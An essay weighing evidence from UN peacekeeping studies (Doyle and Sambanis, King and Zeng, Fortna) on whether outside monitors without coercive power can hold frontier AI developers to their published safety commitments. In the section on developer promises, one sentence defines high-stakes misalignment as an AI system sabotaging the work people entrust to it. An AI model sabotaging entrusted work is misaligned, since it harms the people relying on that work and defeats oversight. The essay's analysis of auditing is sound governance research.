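# Peacekeeping and neutral monitoring as models for third-party checks on AI developers' safety commitments

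## Peace missions, AI safety commitments and the proposed comparison

Peacekeepers are soldiers, police and civilians sent from outside to help former enemies keep a truce or carry out a peace agreement. The United Nations has sent them since 1948, mostly with the agreement of the parties and with little authority to fight those parties. A loosely similar arrangement is taking shape in artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published promises about how they will test and restrict those models, and some now let outside bodies check their conduct. Can a monitor that has no power to compel these developers still get them to keep their promises, as some peace missions reportedly did with former combatants?

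The hope that third-party monitoring can hold AI developers to their safety commitments draws on work by the political scientists Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis. They compared the aftermaths of 124 civil wars and found that some UN missions made peace more likely, depending on their mandate. In practice, the UN distinguishes monitoring an agreement from helping to carry it out, neutrality from impartiality, and a strong mandate from an armed one. People sometimes blur these distinctions by summarizing the finding as showing that neutral monitors can hold parties to an agreement without military force.

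### Mission types, consent and mandates

A mandate is the written list of tasks and powers that a mission receives. Consent is the agreement of the monitored parties to the mission's presence, which they may be able to withdraw. Doyle and Sambanis sorted UN missions into four types, which differ on both counts:

- An *observer mission* is small. It watches a truce and reports, with the host's consent and no power to compel anyone.
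- *Traditional peacekeeping* is a consent-based military presence that polices a buffer zone between the parties and helps with disarmament.
- *Multidimensional peacekeeping* also rests on consent, but the mission helps to carry out a full peace agreement, including elections, police reform and reconstruction.
- *Peace enforcement* is military intervention that does not need the parties' consent.

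The legal basis also differs. Observer missions and both consent-based forms of peacekeeping broadly belong to Chapter VI of the UN Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Peace enforcement belongs to Chapter VII, on threats to the peace and acts of aggression. In practice, the distinction has become less clear. UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* describes "robust" mandates, in which the Security Council lets a consent-based mission use "all necessary means" to protect civilians, deter violent disruption of the political process or help the national authorities keep order. Such a mission may use force at the tactical level, but the host nation or the main parties have still agreed to its presence. Peace enforcement does not require that agreement and may involve warlike force that the Charter normally forbids states to use.

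According to UN Peacekeeping, the parties' consent gives a mission the political and physical freedom to do its work, and a mission without it risks becoming a party to the conflict. Even when leaders sincerely consent, local commanders may refuse, especially where a party is divided or has weak control over its own people.

It can also fade. *The John W. Holmes Lecture* (Doyle, 2007) compares a peacekeeping mandate to a contract for extracting natural resources, in which the investor's bargaining position weakens once the money is invested. When the parties sign, they need the UN, which has not yet spent anything. After the UN has committed staff, funds and reputation, it needs a success that only the parties can deliver, so their leverage grows. As Cambodia's 1993 elections approached, Yasushi Akashi, who led the UN mission there, admitted, "I cannot afford not to succeed."

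A "strong" mandate can mean different things. A multidimensional mission has a stronger mandate than an observer mission because it does more, but it may do so without coercion. Doyle cites El Salvador as a country where assistance and monitoring under Chapter VI were enough. He attributes such results to less damage, fewer factions and a state that still had some capacity. Where conditions were worse, as in Eastern Slavonia (a region of Croatia) and East Timor, the UN needed Chapter VII authority, large and well-equipped contingents, and extensive powers of transitional government. He adds that sending an El Salvador type of operation to Rwanda results in failure.

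A mission can also draw real decision-making power from a treaty rather than from troops, as in Cambodia. The Paris Peace Agreement set up a Supreme National Council of the four Cambodian factions. If they could not agree on a decision, Prince Sihanouk could make it, and if he did not, the decision fell to Akashi. No single faction could veto the process, because all four had accepted this procedure in advance. The Khmer Rouge, one of the four, still defected from central parts of the agreement. When a study reports that strong mandates work, the strength may lie in the number of tasks, in decision rights that the parties signed away, or in soldiers. Only the tasks and the decision rights have an obvious counterpart in auditing.

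### Neutrality and impartiality

The UN's basic principles of peacekeeping, which do not include neutrality, are consent, impartiality, and the non-use of force except in self-defence and defence of the mandate. The main statement of these principles is the Capstone Doctrine of 2008, which the United Nations' *Lesson 1.3 Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2024) presents to trainees as the highest level of peacekeeping policy.

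A neutral monitor takes no side and, in the strict sense, does not say who broke the agreement. An impartial monitor applies the agreement equally to everyone, so it names whoever violates it, even if every violation comes from the same party. UN Peacekeeping compares an impartial peacekeeping operation to a good referee, who favours neither team but still penalises fouls.

Neutrality and impartiality used to go together. In the older kind of mission, as Doyle recounts, states mostly respected a ceasefire line once they had agreed on it, and the UN left if they did not. Troops in a buffer zone could be both neutral and impartial because they seldom had to deal with a persistent violator. That changed when the UN took on civil wars. Factions in Namibia, El Salvador and Cambodia all failed to carry out crucial parts of their agreements within months, in some cases within days.

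In 2000 a UN panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi therefore redefined impartiality as adherence to the Charter and to the objectives of the mandate. The panel said this is "not the same as neutrality", in a passage that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in its casebook. *Impartial Use of Force in United Nations Peacekeeping*, a journal article, quotes the panel's definition of neutrality as "equal treatment of all parties in all cases for all time". The panel objected to neutrality partly on moral grounds. If one party breaks the agreement and the UN still treats all parties alike, the result can be ineffectiveness or, in the summary by GSDRC, a research centre on governance and development, "potential complicity with evil".

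Impartiality is the relevant standard for an audit of AI developers, because an auditor that declined to identify a company in breach would be of little use to the public. Identifying a company will sometimes damage it, however, and the auditor may fear losing access as a result. The UN recognises the same fear in peacekeeping missions and advises against giving in to it, because a mission that fails to apply the rules rigorously loses credibility, which may also lead the parties to withdraw their consent. Whether monitors who depend on consent can follow this advice is an empirical question that doctrine cannot settle.

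### What a developer promises

A safety commitment is a developer's published promise about testing, safeguards or limits, made alone or with others. Some commitments overlap with legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with a Californian transparency law and a European code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Other commitments are single announcements. Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed voluntary actions by the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve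 safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, shows how much such promises vary in firmness. It includes recommendations for the whole industry that the company declines to follow unconditionally on its own. It also requires a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", whose contents Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and on which it grades itself. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for such discoveries. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. That may well be right, but the company ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

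Other parts of the policy are firmer. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the dangers of its models, and anyone can check whether the reports appear on time.

Anthropic also makes a promise about models it uses internally, whether or not it releases them. It must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This applies to risks related to high-stakes misalignment (roughly, an AI system that sabotages the work people entrust to it) or to the automation of research and development.

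This deadline is much harder to check. The 30 days start when the company reaches a judgement, so an outsider would need to know which models it is running internally and when it reached that judgement. "Significantly exceed" has no numerical definition. To find out whether the company reached its judgement too late, or failed to reach one it should have, the outsider would need test results, records of how staff use the model, and the expertise to interpret them. The outsider would also have to compare the published analysis with the unredacted version, and be free to report the outcome. Someone who sees only public documents can confirm that an analysis appeared, but cannot tell whether one is missing. The difficulty is partly visible in the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which includes notes on unreleased models and a heading that identifies one system only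 as "Model 2".

A third-party auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's conduct against its commitments and reports what it finds. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access similar to that of the developer's own staff. Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside check. For one, the company commissions a review about once a year of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so it could presumably establish that an analysis came out within 30 days of the company's judgement, but not that the judgement was sound.

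External reviewers of Risk Reports assess the substance of the reports. They receive a version with few or no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their view of its reasoning within 30 days. They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about the company. Anthropic must arrange this review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance, asks for one. The company picks the reviewers with the trust's approval. The reviewers cannot stop a release. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to release a model, and in some cases they also need the approval of the board and the trust.

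### The counterparts and where they fit badly

The proposed comparison pairs the elements of a peace mission with those of an AI audit. The third column marks the pairs that are open to doubt.

| Peace mission | AI safety audit | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Former combatants | Frontier AI developers | Doubtful: developers are commercial rivals, and a breach may mainly harm outsiders |
| Peace agreement | Published safety commitment | Doubtful: a developer often writes and amends it alone |
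| Mandate | Auditor's terms of engagement | Fairly close |
| Consent to the mission's presence | Access to staff, models and records | Fairly close |
| Mission | Third-party auditor | Close for observer missions, doubtful for the other types |
| Return to war | Breach of a commitment | Doubtful: a war is visible, while a breach may stay hidden |

The word "agreement" in the second row covers different kinds of arrangement. Doyle distinguishes a truce, which only stops the fighting, from a negotiated settlement, which resolves the issues in dispute and creates new institutions. Bargaining over a settlement also tests whether the parties are sincere. A company policy usually has no other signatory, although some commitments, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, involve several companies. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the trust, but the company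 must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Many of these edits were small, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of them, but the February version was a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic said it made the change because a developer that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful rivals. An armed faction that will not disarm first reasons in a similar way, which makes the comparison between developers and combatants more plausible. Some promises in the current policy also depend on what competitors do.

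The comparison appears to be new. Researchers studying how to check AI commitments have drawn mainly on nuclear arms control. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argued that, with enough preparation, checks on the specialised chips used to train AI could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. He found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. An auditor who sees only the models that a developer chooses to disclose would likewise miss undisclosed ones.

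*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses which of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, might have an AI equivalent. It rates a public database of open sources as highly feasible because nobody needs a developer's permission to build one. Voluntary reporting is rated as moderately feasible because it depends on companies' willingness to take part. Compulsory inventories of computing hardware are rated low because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

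Nuclear inspection is the better guide to the technical side of verification, but there are only a handful of arms control regimes to study. With peacekeeping, researchers can compare more than a hundred civil wars, some followed by a UN mission and many not, to look for the effect of a mission.

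## What Doyle and Sambanis measured and found

Doyle and Sambanis (2000), in *International Peacebuilding*, tried to explain why peace lasts after some civil wars and not after others. Many of the 124 wars they studied, all since 1944, had no UN mission, so they could ask whether peace after the others would have lasted without one.

### Two definitions of success

Doyle and Sambanis looked at each country two years after its war had ended. Under their lenient definition, peacebuilding had succeeded if the war was over, lesser violence had stopped, and the country's sovereignty was undivided. The strict definition also required a minimum of political openness. They counted 53 successes under the lenient definition (43% of the wars) and 43 under the strict one (35%).

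These standards are modest. Doyle later said that none of the UN's successes had become a Sweden, though some had arguably reached the level of Los Angeles or Chicago.

Neither definition covers whether the parties kept their agreement, which is what an auditor would check. Doyle and Sambanis measured something closer to whether the agreement served its purpose. In most of the 124 wars, the parties had not signed a treaty at all. Where they had, a country could still count as a success after one of them broke it. Doyle lists Cambodia as a success, although the Khmer Rouge defected from the agreement and the plan to gather the four factions' troops in camps failed.

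### The peacebuilding triangle and the regression

Doyle and Sambanis picture the chances of peace as the area of a triangle whose sides stand for hostility, local capacity and international capacity. Hostility is higher when there are more factions and when the war has killed or displaced more people. Local capacity is lower in poor countries and after heavy damage. International capacity includes the authority the UN receives, its troops and the reconstruction budget.

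Hostility shrinks the area, while local and international capacity each enlarge it, so outsiders can partly make up for what a country lacks. This is why Doyle warned about sending an El Salvador type of operation to Rwanda.

The triangle is a metaphor. To test the ideas behind it, Doyle and Sambanis used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that can take only two values, such as success and failure. It assumes that

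log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of success, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. Each x is a measured feature of the war or its aftermath, such as the number of factions. Software finds the coefficients, the b's, that best fit what happened in the wars. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which a condition multiplies the odds of an outcome if the other measured features stay the same.

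The political scientists King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, obtained the original data and reran the model behind the article's main conclusion. The model covers 122 of the wars and has eleven terms besides the constant. These include the type of war, the number of deaths, the war's duration, the number of factions and the country's electricity consumption before the war, which is a proxy for economic development. The model also includes whether the parties signed a treaty and whether the UN sent a multidimensional mission.

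This equation is simpler than the triangle because a mission multiplies the odds by the same factor in every war. In the triangle, the value of outside help depends on how hostile the parties are and how much the country can do for itself. King and Zeng later based their criticism on this difference.

### The odds ratios

An August 2000 manuscript of the article gives the odds ratios for strict success. The third column of the table applies each ratio to a country that would otherwise have had a 20% chance of strict success. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

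| Condition | Odds ratio | A 20% chance becomes | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional peacekeeping | 22.99 | about 85% | Yes |
| Signed treaty | about 8 | about 68% | Yes |
| Peace enforcement | 2.15 | about 35% | No |
| Traditional peacekeeping | 1.29 | about 24% | No |
| Mediation | 0.46 | about 10% | No |

A 20% chance means one success for every four failures, so the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 22.99 gives odds of about 5.75, and dividing 5.75 by 6.75 gives a probability of 85%. The probability has risen a little more than fourfold, not 23-fold. The same odds ratio would raise another country's chance from 50% to 96%.

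The two significant results match the journal version. King and Zeng reran the published model and got a coefficient of 3.135 for multidimensional missions (an odds ratio of 22.99) and 2.124 for a signed treaty (an odds ratio of about 8.4). They do not print coefficients for the other three conditions, but they note that the article's other models showed no effect for any specific type of UN intervention.

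An odds ratio of 23 is very large for social science, but also very imprecise. The standard error that King and Zeng report implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7 to about 195. For the country with a 20% chance, a multidimensional mission would raise that chance to somewhere between 40% and 98%. Even if the model is right in every other respect, we can conclude only that these missions help, and that the effect could be anywhere from noticeable to enormous.

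The same caution applies to the results that were not significant. Doyle and Sambanis could not distinguish the effect of traditional peacekeeping, with an odds ratio of 1.29, from zero. The UN had sent few missions of any one type, so this result does not establish that traditional peacekeeping is useless.

### Monitoring as one task among many

The study gives some support to the popular summary that neutral monitors hold parties to an agreement without force. Multidimensional missions, which rest on consent, were the only type with a clearly positive result. According to King and Zeng, the data contain seven such missions, and in all seven cases the parties had signed a treaty. So missions that help carry out a signed agreement, with the parties' consent, have a good record.

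But these missions did far more than monitor, and the model has a single yes-or-no variable for the whole package of tasks. The results may therefore show that the package works, but not which tasks are responsible. Doyle and Sambanis never separately tested election oversight, the task that most resembles an audit.

The evidence is much weaker for the types of mission that mainly watch and report. The reported models contain no separate coefficient for observer missions. Fortna (2004), a political scientist who studies peacekeeping, reads the article as offering weaker evidence for observer missions than for multidimensional ones, and none for traditional peacekeeping. This weakens the analogy with AI auditing, because observer missions are the type that most resembles it.

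The regression has no variable for neutrality or impartiality, so the findings don't show whether neutrality affects outcomes. In his lecture, Doyle credits force or inducements that were "impartial, but non-neutral" with rescuing several missions.

Doyle and Sambanis also did not test whether missions can do without force. Consent-based missions often include soldiers, and the two write in the abstract of their 2000 article that multilateral enforcement operations usually succeed in ending the violence. That is compatible with the insignificant odds ratio for enforcement, since strict success requires more than an end to the fighting. Doyle argues in the lecture that even well-designed missions will sometimes need what he calls discrete enforcement, the limited use of force to carry out a key part of a settlement that the parties have already accepted. He blames its absence for part of what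 went wrong in Rwanda and Cyprus.

Doyle and Sambanis found that missions with many civilian tasks, working with the parties' consent after a signed treaty, were associated with better outcomes. We can infer little from this about monitors themselves.

### What the 2006 book adds

Six years later, Doyle and Sambanis returned to the question in *Making War & Building Peace* (2006), with a new data set and a series of case studies. According to Doyle's lecture, the data cover all 129 civil wars between 1945 and 1999.

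The book reports somewhat better results for the lighter types of mission. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2005) summarize its results in *Evaluating Multilateral Interventions in Civil Wars*. They write that all types of UN mandate can have a positive effect, though consent-based operations make the larger difference. They add that the effect depends on whether the mission suits the conflict, and that it is larger in the short run. The book finds that missions help most in the first few years after a war, and that economic development does most to reduce the risk of new fighting over the longer term.

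The book also gives monitoring more prominence. It lists "monitoring and policing implementation" of settlements among the ways UN missions can be effective, along with building institutions and supporting new political actors committed to peace. But here too monitoring is only one item in a list, and it is paired with policing. According to the book, UN missions are poor at intervening in ongoing wars, and they cannot enforce a peace where the parties are not ready for one or where spoilers (groups set on wrecking the process) control the conflict.

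Doyle reports that the triangle explains about 75% of the successes and failures, and he attributes the rest to differences in leadership and tactics. In the 2000 data, someone who predicted failure for every war would have been right 65% of the time by the strict definition and 57% by the lenient one. The comparison is rough because the 75% figure comes from a later, different data set, but it suggests that the triangle improves on this crude guess by perhaps 10 to 20 percentage points.

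Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl used the book's data to test whether it matters who sends the mission. UN missions had a large positive effect, while missions by anyone else had no statistically significant effect. These results held across several definitions of success and several sets of control variables. The two researchers had expected no difference, because if a mission works by supplying capacity that a country lacks, a regional organisation or a group of states should be able to supply it as well as the UN can. They also found some evidence that non-UN missions help when they work alongside a UN one, and that those run by militarily advanced countries may be better at preventing a return to war.

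Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl could not explain the difference. They were sceptical of the explanation many people would give, the UN's legitimacy, partly because it varies from one UN mission to the next, and they had no way to measure it directly. This makes the finding hard to apply to private auditors, because the good record is that of UN missions and nobody knows which of the UN's features a different kind of monitor would need to copy.

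### Success rates before any adjustment

Doyle's lecture also gives simple percentages, without any regression. Peace lasted more than two years after more than 75% of the civil wars that one side won, compared with fewer than 60% of those that ended in a truce or a negotiated settlement. Doyle points out that the second group combines truces, which often break down, with negotiated settlements, more than 86% of which last.

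He then compares settlements with and without a peace operation:

| | Without a peace operation | With a peace operation |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated settlements that last | 88% | 85% |
| Power-sharing settlements that last | under 68% | over 78% |

Doyle gives two reasons not to conclude from the first row that peace operations achieve nothing. The first is a selection effect. Monitors are not sent to cases at random, and the UN tends to receive the most difficult wars, so a mission with an average result may have done well. The second is that missions affect the quality of a peace more than its length. A defeated population may stay quiet because it has no choice. A peace in which former enemies share power is more demanding, and for that kind of peace the figures are at least ten percentage points better with a mission.

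The second row is encouraging, but like the first, it is a raw comparison that selection may distort. Selection can also make the UN look more effective than it is, because parties who consent to a mission may be readier for peace than those who refuse. Researchers can control for the death toll in a regression, but they have no measure of how sincere the leaders were when they signed. The same problem arises with developers that volunteer for outside checks, since they may be the ones that would have kept their promises anyway.

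An increase from 68% to 78% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7, far below the odds ratio of 23. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the lecture's percentages cover peace operations of every type and use the later data. Still, the gap suggests that much of the 23 comes from the model's adjustments for how difficult each war was. If so, the reliability of that estimate depends heavily on whether those adjustments can be trusted.

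### King and Zeng's objection

Statistical adjustment works best when the data include similar cases with and without the treatment, which here means similar wars with and without a peacekeeping mission. King and Zeng argued that these data contain no such pairs, and that Doyle and Sambanis's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the choice of model and hardly at all on the evidence. They did not claim that the conclusion was wrong.

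In their example, a model estimates that each additional year of education raises a person's annual income by $1,000. That may be a good estimate for one more year, but the same equation also implies that 50 more years would add $50,000, and the calculation doesn't show that no one in the data has studied nearly that long. Estimating a value between observed cases is called interpolation, and estimating one beyond them is called extrapolation. In extrapolation, two models that fit the observed cases equally well can give completely different answers.

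King and Zeng used a geometric test to find where the data end, which is easy to see with one variable but not with eleven. Suppose each war is a nail in a corkboard, placed according to two of its features. A rubber band stretched around all the nails marks the boundary of the data, known as the convex hull. Estimating the outcome at a point inside the band is interpolation, and estimating it at a point outside is extrapolation. The test works the same way with more features.

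King and Zeng imagined each of the 122 wars in the model with only one fact changed. If the UN had sent a multidimensional mission, they supposed that it had not, and vice versa. Anyone who says what difference the missions made must compare the real wars with these imagined ones, at least implicitly. None of the 122 imagined wars fell inside the convex hull.

King and Zeng also counted how many real wars were reasonably close to each imagined one, using a measure that averages the differences across all the variables. On average, only 1.3% of the real wars, or fewer than two, were that close.

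Part of the reason is that there were few missions to learn from. They covered only seven wars, about 6% of the total, and those seven were unusual. The parties signed a treaty in all seven, compared with about 20% of the others, and all seven took place in countries with low electricity consumption. Researchers therefore can't use a war in a richer country, or one without a treaty, to estimate what would have happened in the seven without the UN. Some of the other wars ended with a treaty and some happened in poor countries, but a good comparison has to match on every variable at once.

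King and Zeng then showed how much a small change to the model could matter. They added one term, which lets the effect of a mission depend on how long the war had lasted. This is hardly an exotic idea, since the triangle itself implies that the value of a mission varies with the conflict. With the new term, the basic coefficient for multidimensional missions falls from 3.135 to 0.262 and is no longer significant, while each month of war adds 0.037. The resulting odds ratios are very different from the original ones:

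| Length of the war | Odds ratio in the original model | Odds ratio with the added term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23 | about 2 |
| 5 years | 23 | about 12 |
| 10 years | 23 | about 110 |

After a one-year war, UN involvement would raise a country's chance of success from 20% to 85% in the original model and to about 34% in the modified one. King and Zeng observe that a government would draw opposite conclusions from the two models, because the UN can do the most good after the shortest wars in the original model and the least in the modified one.

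The two models gave nearly identical predictions of what actually happened in all but six of the wars. King and Zeng note that the added term is highly significant by the usual test (p = 0.001), so one might even prefer the modified model, although they do not recommend it themselves. The case for it is weaker than that figure suggests, because the term barely improves the overall fit. The log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, rises from −45.6 to −44.9, and a likelihood-ratio test of whether chance could easily produce such an improvement gives a p-value of about 0.22. This conflict between two standard tests over whether the term belongs in the model supports King and Zeng's main point that nobody can choose between the models on the basis of these data.

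### The reply and what survives

Sambanis and Doyle replied in *No Easy Choices* (2007), published in the same volume of *International Studies Quarterly*. In a response to their critics, King and Zeng maintained that most of the disagreements were mathematical questions with provable answers. That is true of some of them, such as whether a point lies inside a convex hull, but how much to trust an estimate for a point outside the hull is a matter of judgement.

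The dispute over this second question continued in 2008, when Sambanis and a co-author, Michaelides, proposed other ways to measure how far a conclusion depends on the model. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, conceded that if the assumptions behind these measures are correct, the measures are appropriate and their own test may be too conservative. But they objected that researchers are usually unsure of such assumptions and cannot check them with observational data, so they saw little point in testing modelling assumptions with a method that requires further assumptions.

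Sambanis and Michaelides reasonably complained that the convex hull test is demanding. King and Zeng acknowledged in 2007 that it becomes more conservative as variables are added, and with eleven terms and 122 wars, many sensible comparisons would fail it. A historian who knows El Salvador and Guatemala well may learn something useful by comparing them, even if a difference on some variable puts the comparison outside the hull. Extrapolation is also acceptable when there is good independent reason to trust the model.

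The original estimate is hard to defend on that last condition. An odds ratio of 23 for every war requires assuming that missions help equally after short wars and long ones. King and Zeng found nothing in the article or the wider literature to justify this assumption. It also fits badly with the theory that Doyle and Sambanis were testing, in which a mission's effect depends on the circumstances. The other check, the count of similar wars, does not rely on the convex hull and gave an equally poor result.

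The odds ratio of 23 should therefore not be used as a forecast for peace missions or for anything modelled on them. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's result for UN missions as a whole held up under many changes to the model, and the case studies in the 2006 book describe ways missions helped. Neither removes the selection problem, because the UN did not choose its wars at random in either the older or the newer data.

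The result for treaties changed less when King and Zeng added their extra term. The coefficient for a signed treaty went from 2.124 to 2.126, and its odds ratio stayed at about 8.4. Parties who want peace are more likely to sign a treaty, so this doesn't prove that treaties cause peace, but an agreement between the parties was a strong predictor of success in both models. A safety policy that a company writes for itself is not based on such an agreement.

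King and Zeng's criticism does not change the evidence on monitoring without other tasks, because the 2000 models never isolated such monitoring. A cleverer analysis of the same seven missions would not help much. King and Zeng stressed that when the data are too thin to answer a question, looking for a better model is futile, and researchers need better data or a different question. The UN has since sent many more missions, and later researchers have separated the unarmed and lightly armed ones from the rest.

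## Later statistical studies of peacekeeping without force

Most later studies agree with Doyle and Sambanis that peace lasts longer where peacekeepers are present. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed this research and urged scholars to study how, when and why peacekeeping works rather than whether it does. How it works matters most for auditing, because an auditor cannot place soldiers between two sides but can report violations to people who can grant or withhold benefits.

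### Fortna's comparison of peace with and without peacekeepers

Fortna's 2004 article, *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, followed 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars. Each ran from a ceasefire until the same parties went back to war or the end of 1999. War resumed in 47 of them. Fortna adapted her list from Doyle and Sambanis's data, so her study is not an independent replication. Her question is also narrower than theirs. She counts any absence of war as peace, and she measures how long it lasted instead of checking once after two years.

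Peacekeepers tended to go where peace was fragile, so a simple comparison of all cases can understate their effect. They went to about 11% of the cases that ended in a victory for one side, after which peace is usually stable, compared with over 60% of those that ended in a treaty and over 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. Across all cases, war resumed in 42% of those without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them. Among the cases since 1989 with no clear winner, war resumed in 8 of the 16 without UN peacekeepers and 8 of the 23 with them.

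Consent-based missions also rarely went to countries with large armies. Nigeria, Mexico, India and the Philippines resisted peacekeeping in their own civil wars while taking part in missions elsewhere. The record of these missions therefore comes mostly from states with weak armies, and it provides little evidence of how a monitor fares with a party strong enough to refuse it, as a leading AI developer might be.

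To adjust for such differences, Fortna used a Cox proportional hazards model. It assumes that

risk of war at time t = baseline risk at time t × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)

The baseline can rise or fall in any way as peace continues. Each condition x, such as the presence of peacekeepers, multiplies the baseline by a constant factor called the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means the risk of renewed war is half as high at every point in time. Fortna's other conditions include how the war ended, its death toll and length, the number of factions, and the country's economic development and army size.

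For the whole period from 1947 to 1999, the hazard ratio for peacekeeping was 0.68, which could easily be due to chance. For the years since 1989, when most peacekeeping in civil wars took place, it was 0.32 and statistically significant, meaning that peacekeepers cut the risk of another war by 68%. UN missions alone cut the risk by about half.

These estimates count a mission's effect only while it is in the country. Peace that holds after the peacekeepers leave counts as evidence that they were not needed. When Fortna also counted peace after missions left as part of their effect, the estimated reduction since 1989 rose from 68% to 84%.

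Fortna thinks her data understate the effect, because lists of civil wars omit many brief ceasefires that collapsed with no peacekeepers present. This argument is only partly convincing, because some of those ceasefires collapsed before any peacekeepers could arrive. Adding them would make missions look more effective than they are.

Fortna's results also cast doubt on the importance of a signed treaty, which strongly predicted success in Doyle and Sambanis's study. In her models, peace lasted somewhat longer after a treaty, but the difference was never statistically significant. The two studies define success differently, so both results could be right. A treaty might do more for political openness and for ending lesser violence than for preventing another war.

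### Missions with and without coercive powers

Fortna also estimated the effect of each type of mission. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means a lower risk of war than without peacekeepers. The estimates include a mission's effect only while it is present.

| Type of mission | Cases since 1989 | War resumed | Hazard ratio, 1989–1999 | Hazard ratio, 1947–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
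| Observer | 7 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Traditional | 8 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Multidimensional | 7 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Enforcement | 12 | 5 | 0.57 | 1.88 |

The most encouraging results for auditors are those for observer missions, which are typically unarmed. Doyle and Sambanis said little about these missions, but Fortna found that they reduced the risk of war by about 80%. This result is statistically significant for the whole period, and her standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to about 94% for the reduction.

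But this estimate rests on eight observer missions, seven of them since 1989. War resumed after one of those seven. If it had resumed after one more, the observer missions' raw failure rate would have been the same as that of multidimensional missions. For the years since 1989 alone, the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 98% to an increase of more than 80%. The four types of mission together had a statistically significant effect in those years, but we can't rank the types.

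Fortna concludes that consent-based peacekeeping is more effective than enforcement. But the enforcement missions had harder cases. All of them followed wars with at least three factions, and they tended to go where the death toll was higher. Her model adjusts for both, but the adjustment is rough because there were only 12 enforcement missions. A safer conclusion is that missions without coercive powers did at least as well in the places that accepted them. We cannot infer that coercive powers did harm, or that an observer mission would have succeeded in Bosnia, which had an enforcement mission.

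Fortna's 2008 book, *Does Peacekeeping Work?*, has better data for these years. According to Wall and Cortright, of the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies at Notre Dame, it covers 94 ceasefires in 60 civil wars from 1989 to 1999 and finds that peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war by 55% to 85%. Craig's *Pay for Peace* (2007) reported similar figures before the book came out and added that they held both for well-armed missions authorised to use force and for missions that the parties had invited to observe disarmament, elections and reforms.

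The ranking of the consent-based missions changed, though. In the article, multidimensional missions had the weakest effect of the three types while they were present. In the book, Fortna writes that they have "the largest substantial effects", while more limited missions have "a clear stabilizing effect". Both studies therefore support the finding that missions can work without coercive powers, but only the article provides evidence that pure monitoring works as well as a mission with many civilian tasks.

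### Matching similar wars

Fortna's models are also regressions, so part of King and Zeng's objection to the original study applies to them. Matching is more cautious. The researcher pairs each war that had a mission with a similar war that had none, compares their outcomes, and sets aside wars that have no close counterpart. The result then depends less on the choice of equation.

In a 2008 article, Gilligan and Sergenti applied the method to conflicts since the end of the Cold War. They found that UN missions helped sustain peace once the fighting had stopped, but had no effect when they arrived during a war. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri (2017), in *Effectiveness of Peacekeeping Operations*, count the article among the few studies that test both whether missions sustain peace and whether they shorten wars.

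This is good evidence that the benefit after civil wars does not come from an arbitrary choice of statistical model. But researchers can match wars only on what they can measure, which excludes how sincere the leaders were. The result also concerns UN interventions in general, so it doesn't show which kinds of mission or which activities produced the benefit.

In auditing, a developer that has made a commitment and broadly intends to keep it is somewhat like a party after a ceasefire. A developer that rejects the commitment, or is already breaking it because it expects rivals to do the same, is more like a party that is still fighting. Gilligan and Sergenti's results offer no support for sending a monitor in the second case.

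### Benefits that depend on compliance

If many successful missions had no coercive powers, something else must have influenced the parties. Fortna's fieldwork in Mozambique suggests that money may have been one influence. She told Craig that the country became peaceful in the 1990s partly because the UN paid rebel leaders not to return to war, which she called "blatant co-option". Government officials also had a reason to keep the peace, because thousands of peacekeepers and aid workers were renting homes and spending money, and everybody knew that this income would disappear if the war resumed.

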